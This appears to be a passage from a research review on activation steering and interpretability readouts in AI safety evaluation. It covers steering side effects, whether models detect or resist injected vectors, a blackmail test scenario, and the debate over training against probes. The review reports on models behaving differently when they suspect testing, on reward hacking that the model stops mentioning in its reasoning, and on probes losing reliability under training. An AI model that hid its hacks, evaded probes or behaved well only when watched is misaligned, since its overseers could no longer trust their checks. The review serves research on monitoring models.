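The larger Qwen models were more sensitive to steering than the smallest one, although the 14-billion-parameter model shifted most under this attack. In every model except Qwen 3B, the overlap predicted a vector's effect very well, but removing it eliminated only about a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers restore the removed part. The overlap could also mostly reflect some other property of the vector that causes more of the effect.

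Other evidence suggests that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction is not a reliable safety check, so a developer can't assume that a vector is safe because it points away from that direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared about 50 vectors in each of three models. The correlation between overlap and the effect on refusals was between −0.11 and −0.22, and none of these values was clearly different from zero. It should have been clearly positive if overlap predicted the effect. The study used different vectors from Li and colleagues and didn't attack the models, so overlap may still matter in the conditions they studied.

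### Effects on other behaviour

Steering can accidentally change many behaviours besides refusal. Ong and colleagues steered models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours, from empathy to caution with numbers. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steering vector. Most were modest, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

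Many of these effects followed a common pattern, in which a vector made answers either longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer. Others were harder to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between the two vectors could predict both results, because it gives the same value whichever vector comes first.

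In a small check, steering with random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. An unrelated concept vector is likely to have side effects of its own, so it is a more demanding control than a random one. This may be why Read and colleagues found such large effects from unrelated control vectors.

Steering a model in one area of safety can also change its behaviour in others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models to change refusals, hallucination or bias, and tested them in nine areas. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political leaning 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, were the most vulnerable to side effects.

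### Steering compared with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a suite for testing methods that make a model's answers express a given concept. The suite compares each method's intended effect with its side effects. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One of the 15 metrics scores how clearly the answers express the concept, and 11 track side effects, including those on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. The remaining three concern other languages and the amount and choice of training data.

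On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt also caused more side effects overall. This result didn't depend on counting all the side effects equally. It held in more than 99.8% of a million random weightings of the 11 metrics, and in 89% to 92% of weightings concentrated on a few metrics.

The table shows results for the larger model on English prompts, with every score on a scale from 0 to 2. "Difference of averages" is the subtraction used to compute many of the vectors for evaluation awareness. A-PSR is a newer method that learns a direction and adjusts the direction's strength from token to token. The random control is a difference of averages computed with shuffled labels.

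| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Methods that learn their intervention through training generally did better than those that only use statistics of the activations, such as the difference of averages. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, although some weak vectors slightly improved unrelated abilities. Prompts in other languages mostly preserved the intended effect but often increased the side effects. With Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, the difference of averages reduced the larger model's relevance by 0.67 points instead of 0.38.

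These results are a good reason to prompt a model rather than steer it when the aim is to change what it writes about. They are less informative about evaluation awareness, where a model might treat the prompt as false. But they suggest that the simplest way of building a steering vector, which is common in safety experiments, is crude.

### How strong steering can be

Steering can be too weak to have a visible effect or so strong that it makes the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows how narrow the usable range can be. At strength 1, all 313 of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to harmful requests were coherent, and only one was also harmful. At strength 3, 63 answers were coherent, and at strength 5, only four were. A count of coherent harmful answers could therefore be low because the steering did nothing or because it made the answers incoherent. An evaluator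 who saw only that count might conclude that strong steering had made the model safe.

The limit differs between vectors and models, so an evaluator can't look it up. For each vector, Ong and colleagues searched for the widest range of steering strengths that left the model's text intact. For Gemma-3-12B, the maximum ranged from 2% to 10% of a typical activation's length, depending on the vector. For Qwen2.5-7B, the usable ranges were about ten times as wide. They later discovered that they had steered Gemma-3-4B with three vectors at 2.5 times their limits, and warned that those results might be inflated.

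*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) points out that safety evaluations of steered models focus on harmfulness and refusals and tend not to measure coherence. Measuring coherence alone isn't enough either, because Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector weakened refusals while answers to harmless questions improved.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

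In several of the experiments on evaluation awareness, steering worked poorly when it used the direction from a probe, even one that detects tests reliably. The reason seems to be that steering needs a direction that later layers use to produce the behaviour, whereas a probe only needs one along which two groups of activations differ.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared directions for detecting invented places with the direction for refusing to answer. They asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, but the model still often made up an answer. A detection direction based on the model's output vocabulary was about 83° from the refusal direction (cosine 0.12). Steering with another detection direction, built from average activations,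 made the model invent more answers.

There was also no single direction for detecting invented names. The two detection directions separated the groups almost perfectly, yet they were about 83° apart. Turning a detection direction 15° towards refusal worked much better. Refusals rose from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible-sounding inventions, with only one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. The turned direction contains some refusal by design, but the low number of false refusals suggests that it did more than make the model refuse everything.

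A single direction could both detect and control output format. But when Galeone and colleagues built a separate detection direction from activations, it was also nearly perpendicular to the one that controlled format. They therefore warn against using the angle between two directions to predict whether steering will work.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner give a more mechanical explanation in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*. They describe two features in a Claude model that both seem to represent green. Both are active when the model is asked for the colour of grass, and they are strongest on similar passages. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The results differ because the first feeds into later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second feeds into features for hex codes, the numbers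 that represent colours in software. When the model is asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then tested whether these connections help predict which feature will steer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one had an effect on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking gives 0.5. With only the passages that activated each feature most, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens each feature directly promotes lowered it to 0.355. This is still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary.

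Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises one blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and strengthened each one. Only one made the model commit blackmail, and it was the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. An evaluator who had tried just one of the others could have taken the lack of effect as evidence that desperation doesn't matter.

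### Can careful steering avoid the side effects?

Much of this evidence comes from steering vectors that researchers applied to every prompt, often with little effort to protect other behaviour. Steering could do less damage with a better choice of vector, layer, strength and condition for applying it, and there is some evidence for each.

Xiong and colleagues built a new steering vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. On plain harmful requests, Llama-3 gave harmful answers 5% of the time with this vector, compared with 36% with the compliance vector and 4% without steering. Under attack, the rates were 76% with the new vector, 93% with the compliance vector and 73% without steering. The new vector kept half of the compliance vector's small gain in helpfulness, lowering refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%. They tested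 this on only one model, but it shows that steering can increase compliance with harmless requests without greatly increasing compliance with harmful ones.

The choice of layer or feature can matter as much as the choice of concept. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), probes at two layers of a Qwen model detected empathy perfectly, but steering succeeded 75% of the time at one layer and 58% at the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes sparse autoencoder features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and argues that earlier work got weak results because it used the wrong features.

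Researchers can also limit how much steering disturbs the model. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) looks for the least disruptive change that still moves an activation far enough in the chosen direction without altering its length, and reports a better balance between steering effect and capability. Conditional methods steer only when the input meets a set condition, leaving other prompts unaffected. Siu and colleagues used a simpler filter, which rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token predictions too much on harmless prompts. They still found substantial side effects, which makes sense because a vector that barely affects harmless prompts can still affect harmful ones.

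Some side effects may also be predictable. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to learn how activations at the steered layer relate to those a few layers later, then estimated how each vector would change 67 probe scores at the later layer. The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the effects it expected to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. This could help a developer decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace testing. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests on the steered model whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

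Some of these remedies are unsuitable for an evaluator who steers a model to find out whether it behaves well only in tests. A developer can preserve refusals by building them into a vector. If an evaluator did the same with a vector that suppresses test awareness, the model might keep refusing even if it had refused only because it recognised the test, and the evaluator would then miss the behaviour they were looking for.

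## Whether models notice, resist or control changes to their activations

An evaluator who steers a model into treating a test as real use relies on the model not noticing the steering. Ordinary users can't alter a model's activations, so a model that noticed such a change would have good reason to suspect it was being tested, which is the belief the evaluator is trying to remove. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, point out that safety evaluations often assume, without saying so, that steering is invisible to the model.

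Every layer after the steered one computes on the altered activations, so steering always leaves some trace. It is less certain that a model can distinguish this trace from the effect of an ordinary input. Even if it can, it may not report the steering or change its behavior in response.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested whether nine Claude models could detect thoughts injected into their activations. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word, recorded its activations just before the answer and subtracted the average for other words. In a separate prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector on some trials and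 nothing on others.

An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified it correctly. The report had to come first because a model steered toward the concept of dust might write about dust and then infer from its own text that something was odd. Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one.

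Lindsey tested whether steering simply makes a model more inclined to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. Yes answers did not increase.

The 20% figure is a best case. Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones could make the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything in an answer that the vector had affected. After an injection of "ocean", it said, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Opus 4.1 didn't report random vectors until they had a much larger norm, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

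Lindsey's prompt also told the model what to look for, which an evaluator running a safety test would not do. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, so newer models may do better. Among the other models, however, capability predicted performance poorly.

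In another experiment, Lindsey replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude models normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that answer, they were more likely to accept the word as intended. The models therefore seem to use their earlier activations to some extent when judging whether a text is their own. This matters for research that edits a model's written reasoning, because a model might likewise recognise that an inserted sentence came from someone else and give it less weight.

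### Why a denial is weak evidence

A model's activations can carry information about an injected vector even when the model answers that there was no injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this happens in Gemma 3 27B. Some features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "No" by default. Other features respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates. The model reports an injection only if that suppression is strong enough.

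At a moderate steering strength, Gemma reported 10.8% of injections. Removing the direction associated with refusals from its activations raised this to 63.8%, but also raised false positives from zero to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, adding a single trained vector to the model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the vector's training, without meaningfully increasing false positives. The researchers suspect that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts or internal states.

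Training had also helped create the ability, as well as hiding it. Before any chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each training stage, first distinguished the two cases after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. By contrast, *qwen introspection* describes a small Qwen model that had learned in training to deny it could introspect, so asking it directly about an injection was no use.

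Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a multiple-choice test to avoid judging free-form answers. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and the researchers read its choice from its scores for the first token of the answer. Gemma 3 12B chose the right word in 66% of injected trials, averaged over six kinds of label, against 10% for guessing among the ten words. It correctly answered "none" in 88% of trials without an injection. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44% and 63%, so it reported a change in more than a third of the trials without one. The researchers kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so a typical concept would probably give lower scores.

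One set of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and another set in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the first set to its values from a clean run tended to make the model answer "none", even though the second set still carried the location. An evaluator who relied on the answer would conclude that the model had detected nothing.

There is some dispute about whether such reports count as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell steered trials from unsteered ones better than chance, but notes that a model could report where a signal came from just by recognising the signature that an intervention leaves. This distinction matters less for safety evaluation than for philosophy, because a model that only recognises the signature of steering may still have enough information to suspect a test.

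### Training models to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injections. They made vectors for 500 concepts in much the same way as Lindsey and added them at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. The rest included prompts that suggested the wrong concept, as well as clean prompts and random vectors, for which the right answer was that there was no injection. The table shows results for 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

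| Model | Detected before training (%) | Detected after training (%) | Concept named correctly after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

None of the trained models gave a false positive on a clean input in this test. In a separate comparison of token positions, Gemma 2 gave false positives 4% to 6% of the time, so the true rate may not be zero. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor, which suggests a developer could produce this ability without much effort.

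The paper also explains mathematically why detection should be possible. Let H be the activation at the steered token. It varies from prompt to prompt around an average μ, and the matrix Σ describes how much it varies in each direction. Steering changes H to H′ = H + αv. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best detector for a known vector v computes

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H′ − μ)

and reports steering when s is large. The score measures how far the activation has moved along v, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The gap between the average scores with and without steering, measured in standard deviations, is the signal-to-noise ratio:

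SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Suppose v has length 1 and activations normally vary along it with a standard deviation of 2, independently of other directions. The ratio is then α/2. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch 9% of steered inputs at α = 2, 37% at α = 4 and 95% at α = 8.

Gemma 2 had an even sharper threshold, detecting none of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Many kinds of detector would produce a curve like this, so the match only modestly supports the formula. The results do suggest that a trained detector can miss weak steering, although steering that weak may have little effect on behaviour. The formula covers a single token, and an evaluator who steers at every token gives the model more chances to notice.

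The formula also assumes that the detector has access to v. To test detection without that access, Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave Gemma 2 vectors of the same length computed in other ways. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of injections when the cosine between the new vector and the familiar kind was about 0.8 or higher, and 64% when it was 0.7. At cosines below 0.3, it detected only 1% to 9%, and it detected no injections of random directions.

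The model had therefore learned to recognise a family of directions rather than react to every disturbance, partly because its training rewarded it for answering no to random vectors. An evaluator could try to evade such a detector by using an unfamiliar direction, but that may also steer the model towards something other than what the evaluator intended. Many vectors for evaluation awareness are differences between average activations, like the vectors these models learned to detect, but they represent beliefs about a situation rather than single words.

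The researchers also followed the injected vectors through Gemma 2. Vectors for different concepts initially pointed in different directions, but later layers gradually turned their effects towards a shared direction that led to a detection report. One fixed linear formula predicted the change at the final layer well. Adding only this predicted change at the final layer gave a 50.3% probability of a detection report, compared with 50.2% for ordinary steering and 32.6% for adding the original vector at that layer. The untrained model transforms vectors similarly, but the resulting direction does not lead to a report. Training therefore seems to have redirected an existing computation, which is another reason not to take an untrained model's denial at face value.

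### Detection without resistance

Models trained to detect steering became easier to steer after training, although they might have been expected to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five of these models 150 factual questions while steering each towards a particular wrong answer. Averaged over six steering strengths, the share of answers that matched the target rose from 14% before training to 40% afterwards in Gemma 2, and from 24% to 29% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The other three models fell in between.

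Part of this increase is less alarming than it looks, because the untrained models often gave incoherent answers under strong steering, and these don't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, but many of their answers were the wrong one that the vector promoted.

The results on harmful requests are similarly complicated, because detection training weakened Qwen 2.5 32B's refusals even without steering. The unsteered model complied with 1% of these requests before training and 23% afterwards. At the highest strength, a compliance vector raised these rates to 19% and 55%, so it had a larger effect on the trained model (32 points, compared with 18).

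Training also damaged other abilities. Gemma 2's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the weight changes at 90% of full strength kept detection intact but raised the score only to 33.2%. The damage was smaller in the Qwen models.

These experiments show that learning to report steering does not automatically help a model resist it. Nobody had trained these models to resist, so the results are a poor guide to what a more capable model would do if it could detect steering without such damage. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think resistance would require a separate training objective, such as rewarding correct answers during steering.

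A model that can't cancel the vector could still mislead an evaluator if it concludes from the steering that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. The factual questions and harmful requests measured how often the vector had its intended effect, which wouldn't reveal this reasoning.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models correct themselves while still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 everyday questions while strengthening an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every token. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained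 an irrelevant law from optics, presumably because the steering had continued.

McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted a response only if the model openly started again and its last attempt was better than its first. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of steered responses, and each of the four smaller models in fewer than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials. The count doesn't measure how often models resist steering without saying so.

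Restarts were most common within a narrow middle range of steering strengths. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering left it unable to write a coherent correction.

The model may have restarted because it detected the change in its activations, or because it noticed that its text was off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginnings of steered answers. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the copy's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, so the model need not have detected the steering.

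It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after restarting. The researchers scored three kinds of text from the steered model for relevance in 447 cases. Text with no helpful beginning scored 8.7, text that continued an on-topic passage from an unsteered model scored 30.4, and text the model wrote after its own correction scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the steering vector.

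Limited evidence suggests that some internal features contribute to self-correction. Switching off 26 features associated with it reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses, while switching off comparable random features did not reduce them. Judging by their labels, the 26 features have no single clear function, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

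Prompting had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, its rate of successful recoveries rose to 14.8%. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed.

These vectors produced obvious mistakes, such as mentioning body positions in an answer about probability. A vector that removes a model's belief that it is being tested may produce less obvious mistakes. If so, this kind of recovery would be rarer. McKenzie and colleagues have not tested vectors for evaluation awareness, honesty or harmful behaviour. The restarts mainly involve the feedback loop through altered text, out of the four, because the model reacts to what steering made it write.

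### Whether a model can move its own activations

A model with precise control over its activations could lower a probe's score while continuing to behave badly. Lindsey tested for a simple form of control by asking Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Under both instructions, the models' activations represented the word more strongly than a set of unrelated words, but the effect was stronger when the models were told to think about it. Mentioning the word in the prompt could explain some of the activity, so the difference between the two instructions is better evidence of control. Every model Lindsey tested showed this difference.

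In neurofeedback experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, models could move their activations towards a requested label and learned, to some extent, to predict which label their activations would give a new sentence. Both tasks were easier for some activation directions, particularly those with a clear meaning, than for others. The models had much weaker control when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the models wrote their own.

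Aoki and colleagues argue that even when researchers supply the sentence, the model may just be following the examples. It may plan to write a kind sentence, and its activations may reflect that plan even though the researchers' sentence replaces its own. In their own repeated-sentence experiment, the effects were small, and they were significant and in the expected direction in 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure. More than half of these 45 came from the sentiment dataset. They point out that a model could fail this test and still have the ability being tested.

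*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that models monitor themselves. The study injected a hidden state representing a different belief while leaving the text unchanged, and found a causal link between such states and the models' reports. This is evidence of some ability to report an internal state, but not of an ability to change one deliberately.

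### Looking for steering that escapes detection

If a model might detect steering, an evaluator could search for settings that change its behaviour without the model reporting the change. A prototype tool from 2026 does this by trying many combinations of layer and strength. At each setting, a second model judges how strongly the injected concept appears in answers to open-ended requests, and the tool rejects settings that make answers incoherent or too often wrong. To measure detection, the tool explains the experiment to the steered model, starts that model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, and checks whether the model goes on to name the injected concept.

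The developer tried the tool on Gemma 3 27B with three concepts. For "silk", one setting scored 48% for effect and 0% for detection. For "garlic", almost every setting with an effect above 30% had a detection rate above 90%. For "wrists", a few settings looked promising but had too few trials to confirm. An evaluator therefore can't choose one safe strength and use it for every vector.

Qwen3-32B named the right concept in only one of 14,040 trials. The model may rarely detect or report injections, but the steering also had little effect, with a score of at most 5.6%.

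The low detection scores are hard to interpret even for Gemma. The tool prompts the model to name the concept, but a model could detect a disturbance without being able to name it. The developer accepts that the model may detect changes it doesn't report, and has not yet checked the "silk" setting with readouts of the model's internals. Choosing the lowest score from many noisy measurements also favours settings that scored low by chance. Searching for low scores could even select vectors that suppress the report without making the change harder for the model to detect.

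Models that haven't been trained to detect steering seldom report it, especially when nobody has told them to look for it, but their denials are unreliable. None of these experiments tested whether detecting the steering makes a model behave better in a safety test.

If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, detecting the steering would make it look safer than it is. Good behaviour under steering would then be weak evidence of safety, but detection could not explain bad behaviour. Detection could instead make models like QwQ look less safe than they are, because they carried out more harmful tasks when Abdelnabi and Salem steered them to be more aware of testing.

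## What happens when internal measurements are used in training

Steering changes a model for one run, but training with an internal measurement changes its weights. If a developer penalises high scores on a deception probe and the scores fall, the model may have become more honest, or the training may have made the probe worse at detecting deception.

Researchers disagree about whether that risk is worth taking. Some want to use readouts only for evaluation, while others think training on internals could prevent faults that training on outputs can't. One of the clearest measurements of the problem comes from written reasoning rather than activations.

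### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through an unintended shortcut) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

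If the 26% increase applied to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, although it had probably increased.

The penalty is more likely than ordinary training to have made the model less talkative about its shortcuts, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and the size of the effect may not carry over to other developers' models. Cheng notes that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do. *Developing Gemini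 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### The case for keeping readouts out of training

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the best-known argument against training on readouts in a 2025 post, "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes its central rule: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." X is the model's final output, M is the method that produced it, and T is the technique for analysing that method. Mowshowitz argues that developers use T to find out when a model is misbehaving, and that training on T would cost them this ability when they most need it.

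Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2022, which Byrnes also quotes. A developer who optimises against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. The developer can't tell from the detector's score how much of each they are getting.

A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still compare it with the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still look at the activations. A critic of training on internals, replying to a post by Neel Nanda, argued that training on the activations too leaves no earlier stage to check. The same critic expects companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

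Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but not about every possible system. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are in separate parts that learn in different ways. A reward can depend on what someone believes about a friend's suffering but directly change only their desires, not the beliefs that triggered it. Language models have no such separation, and Byrnes accepts that the approach might fail even in a system that had it.

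Others would allow training on readouts under tight restrictions. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes doing it once, with no capability training afterwards. Its main concern is repeated rounds, in which further training produces new bad behaviours and the readout removes only the ones it can detect. The restriction would be hard to keep to, because a developer that found a flaw or wanted a better model would have to forgo further capability training or start from an earlier version.

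### The case for finding out

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to this view in February 2026 in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, that outputs are proxies too, and that whether internals are a worse proxy is an empirical question. Some goals may also be easier to specify with internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, or behaving well for reasons other than being watched.

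Much of Nanda's argument depends on the claim that training finds the easiest way to increase reward. If a model can do well on a task by behaving as the developer wants, the readout only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. It has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well. On this view, a developer should worry more about using a readout to forbid something the task rewards than about using it to choose between two ways of doing the task.

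Nanda is more worried about developers who retrain the probe every hundred steps or so. Training against a fixed probe may spoil that probe, but researchers can probably build another. Training against a repeatedly retrained probe selects against the property that makes any such probe possible, and may leave a model whose activations are hard to probe at all. Unfortunately, retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

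Nanda also doubts that training on readouts would sacrifice much. In February, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector and described the use of interpretability in Anthropic's pre-release reports as experimental, with no major conclusion depending on it. These doubts are a fair objection to treating readouts as a proven safeguard, but a weaker argument for training on them, because a readout too unreliable to judge a model is also a doubtful source of rewards.

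The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nanda defends research into these methods but takes no firm position on using them to train leading models. That use seemed unlikely in the near future because it would require changing complicated training systems, though one commenter thought the changes would take only a few days.

### Two ways to use a probe's score

A developer can put the same score into training in two quite different ways. Let p(h) be a probe's score for bad behaviour, computed from the activation h, and let λ set the size of the penalty. The first way adds the score to the loss:

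L = L(task) + λ p(h)

To reduce the loss L, training computes how each weight affects the activations h and how h affects the probe's score p. Part of the resulting update therefore pushes the activations directly toward values with a lower probe score.

The second way subtracts the score from the reward in reinforcement learning:

R(y) = R(task) − λ p(h)

update = average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the model's probability of writing it, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. The probe contributes only a number to the reward. Suppose two answers both earn a task reward of 1, the probe gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and λ is 0.5. Their rewards are then 0.6 and 0.9. The first is 0.15 below their average and the second is 0.15 above it, so training makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. No part of the update pushes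 the model to write the first answer with different activations.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 literature review by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Aether, takes this distinction from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues, who prove it for standard reinforcement learning methods. The review cautions that indirect pressure can still favour answers on which the probe happens to do badly, and that the activations can change as a side effect. The penalty in Google's run was presumably also indirect, and silent hacking still rose.

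According to the review, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models with two penalties, one from a deception probe and one for moving too far from the original model. When both penalties were high enough, training produced honest models that passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they studied.

A probe can also become unreliable when nobody trains against it. In one experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task that rewarded cheating reduced the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on that task still scored 1.00, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probes no longer detected it. Adding a probe penalty did not make the underlying change in activations any larger. Never training on readouts therefore doesn't guarantee that old readouts keep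 working, and evaluators need to recheck them after any substantial training.

The review also describes a test in which a model solved programming problems and could access the function that graded it. A penalty from a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated measured cheating in every run. It worked better than a penalty based on correct labels for whether the model had cheated, with enough errors added to lower their accuracy to 90%. The researchers suspected that the probe was responding to early signs of cheating. In a minority of runs, they also saw signs that the probe had become less reliable, so a result of zero cheating needs confirmation from a measure that wasn't used in training.

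A developer may not need a probe during training when cheating is easy to see in the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that the hacks that emerged in its setting were often low-effort and obvious. Subtle hacks, for which probes would be most useful, rarely appeared during training. In such cases, a developer could penalise cheating that is visible in the output and use the probe only for evaluation.

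### Probes as a reward for correcting mistakes

*Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most detailed example of putting a readout to constructive use. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. One probe located individual claims, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a response. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The researchers had trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check facts.

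The reward was the probe's score multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic, so a high probe score alone was not enough. The model in training wrote each response, a frozen copy of the original Gemma read it, and the researchers ran the reward probes on the frozen copy's activations. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore couldn't raise the reward unless they changed the text.

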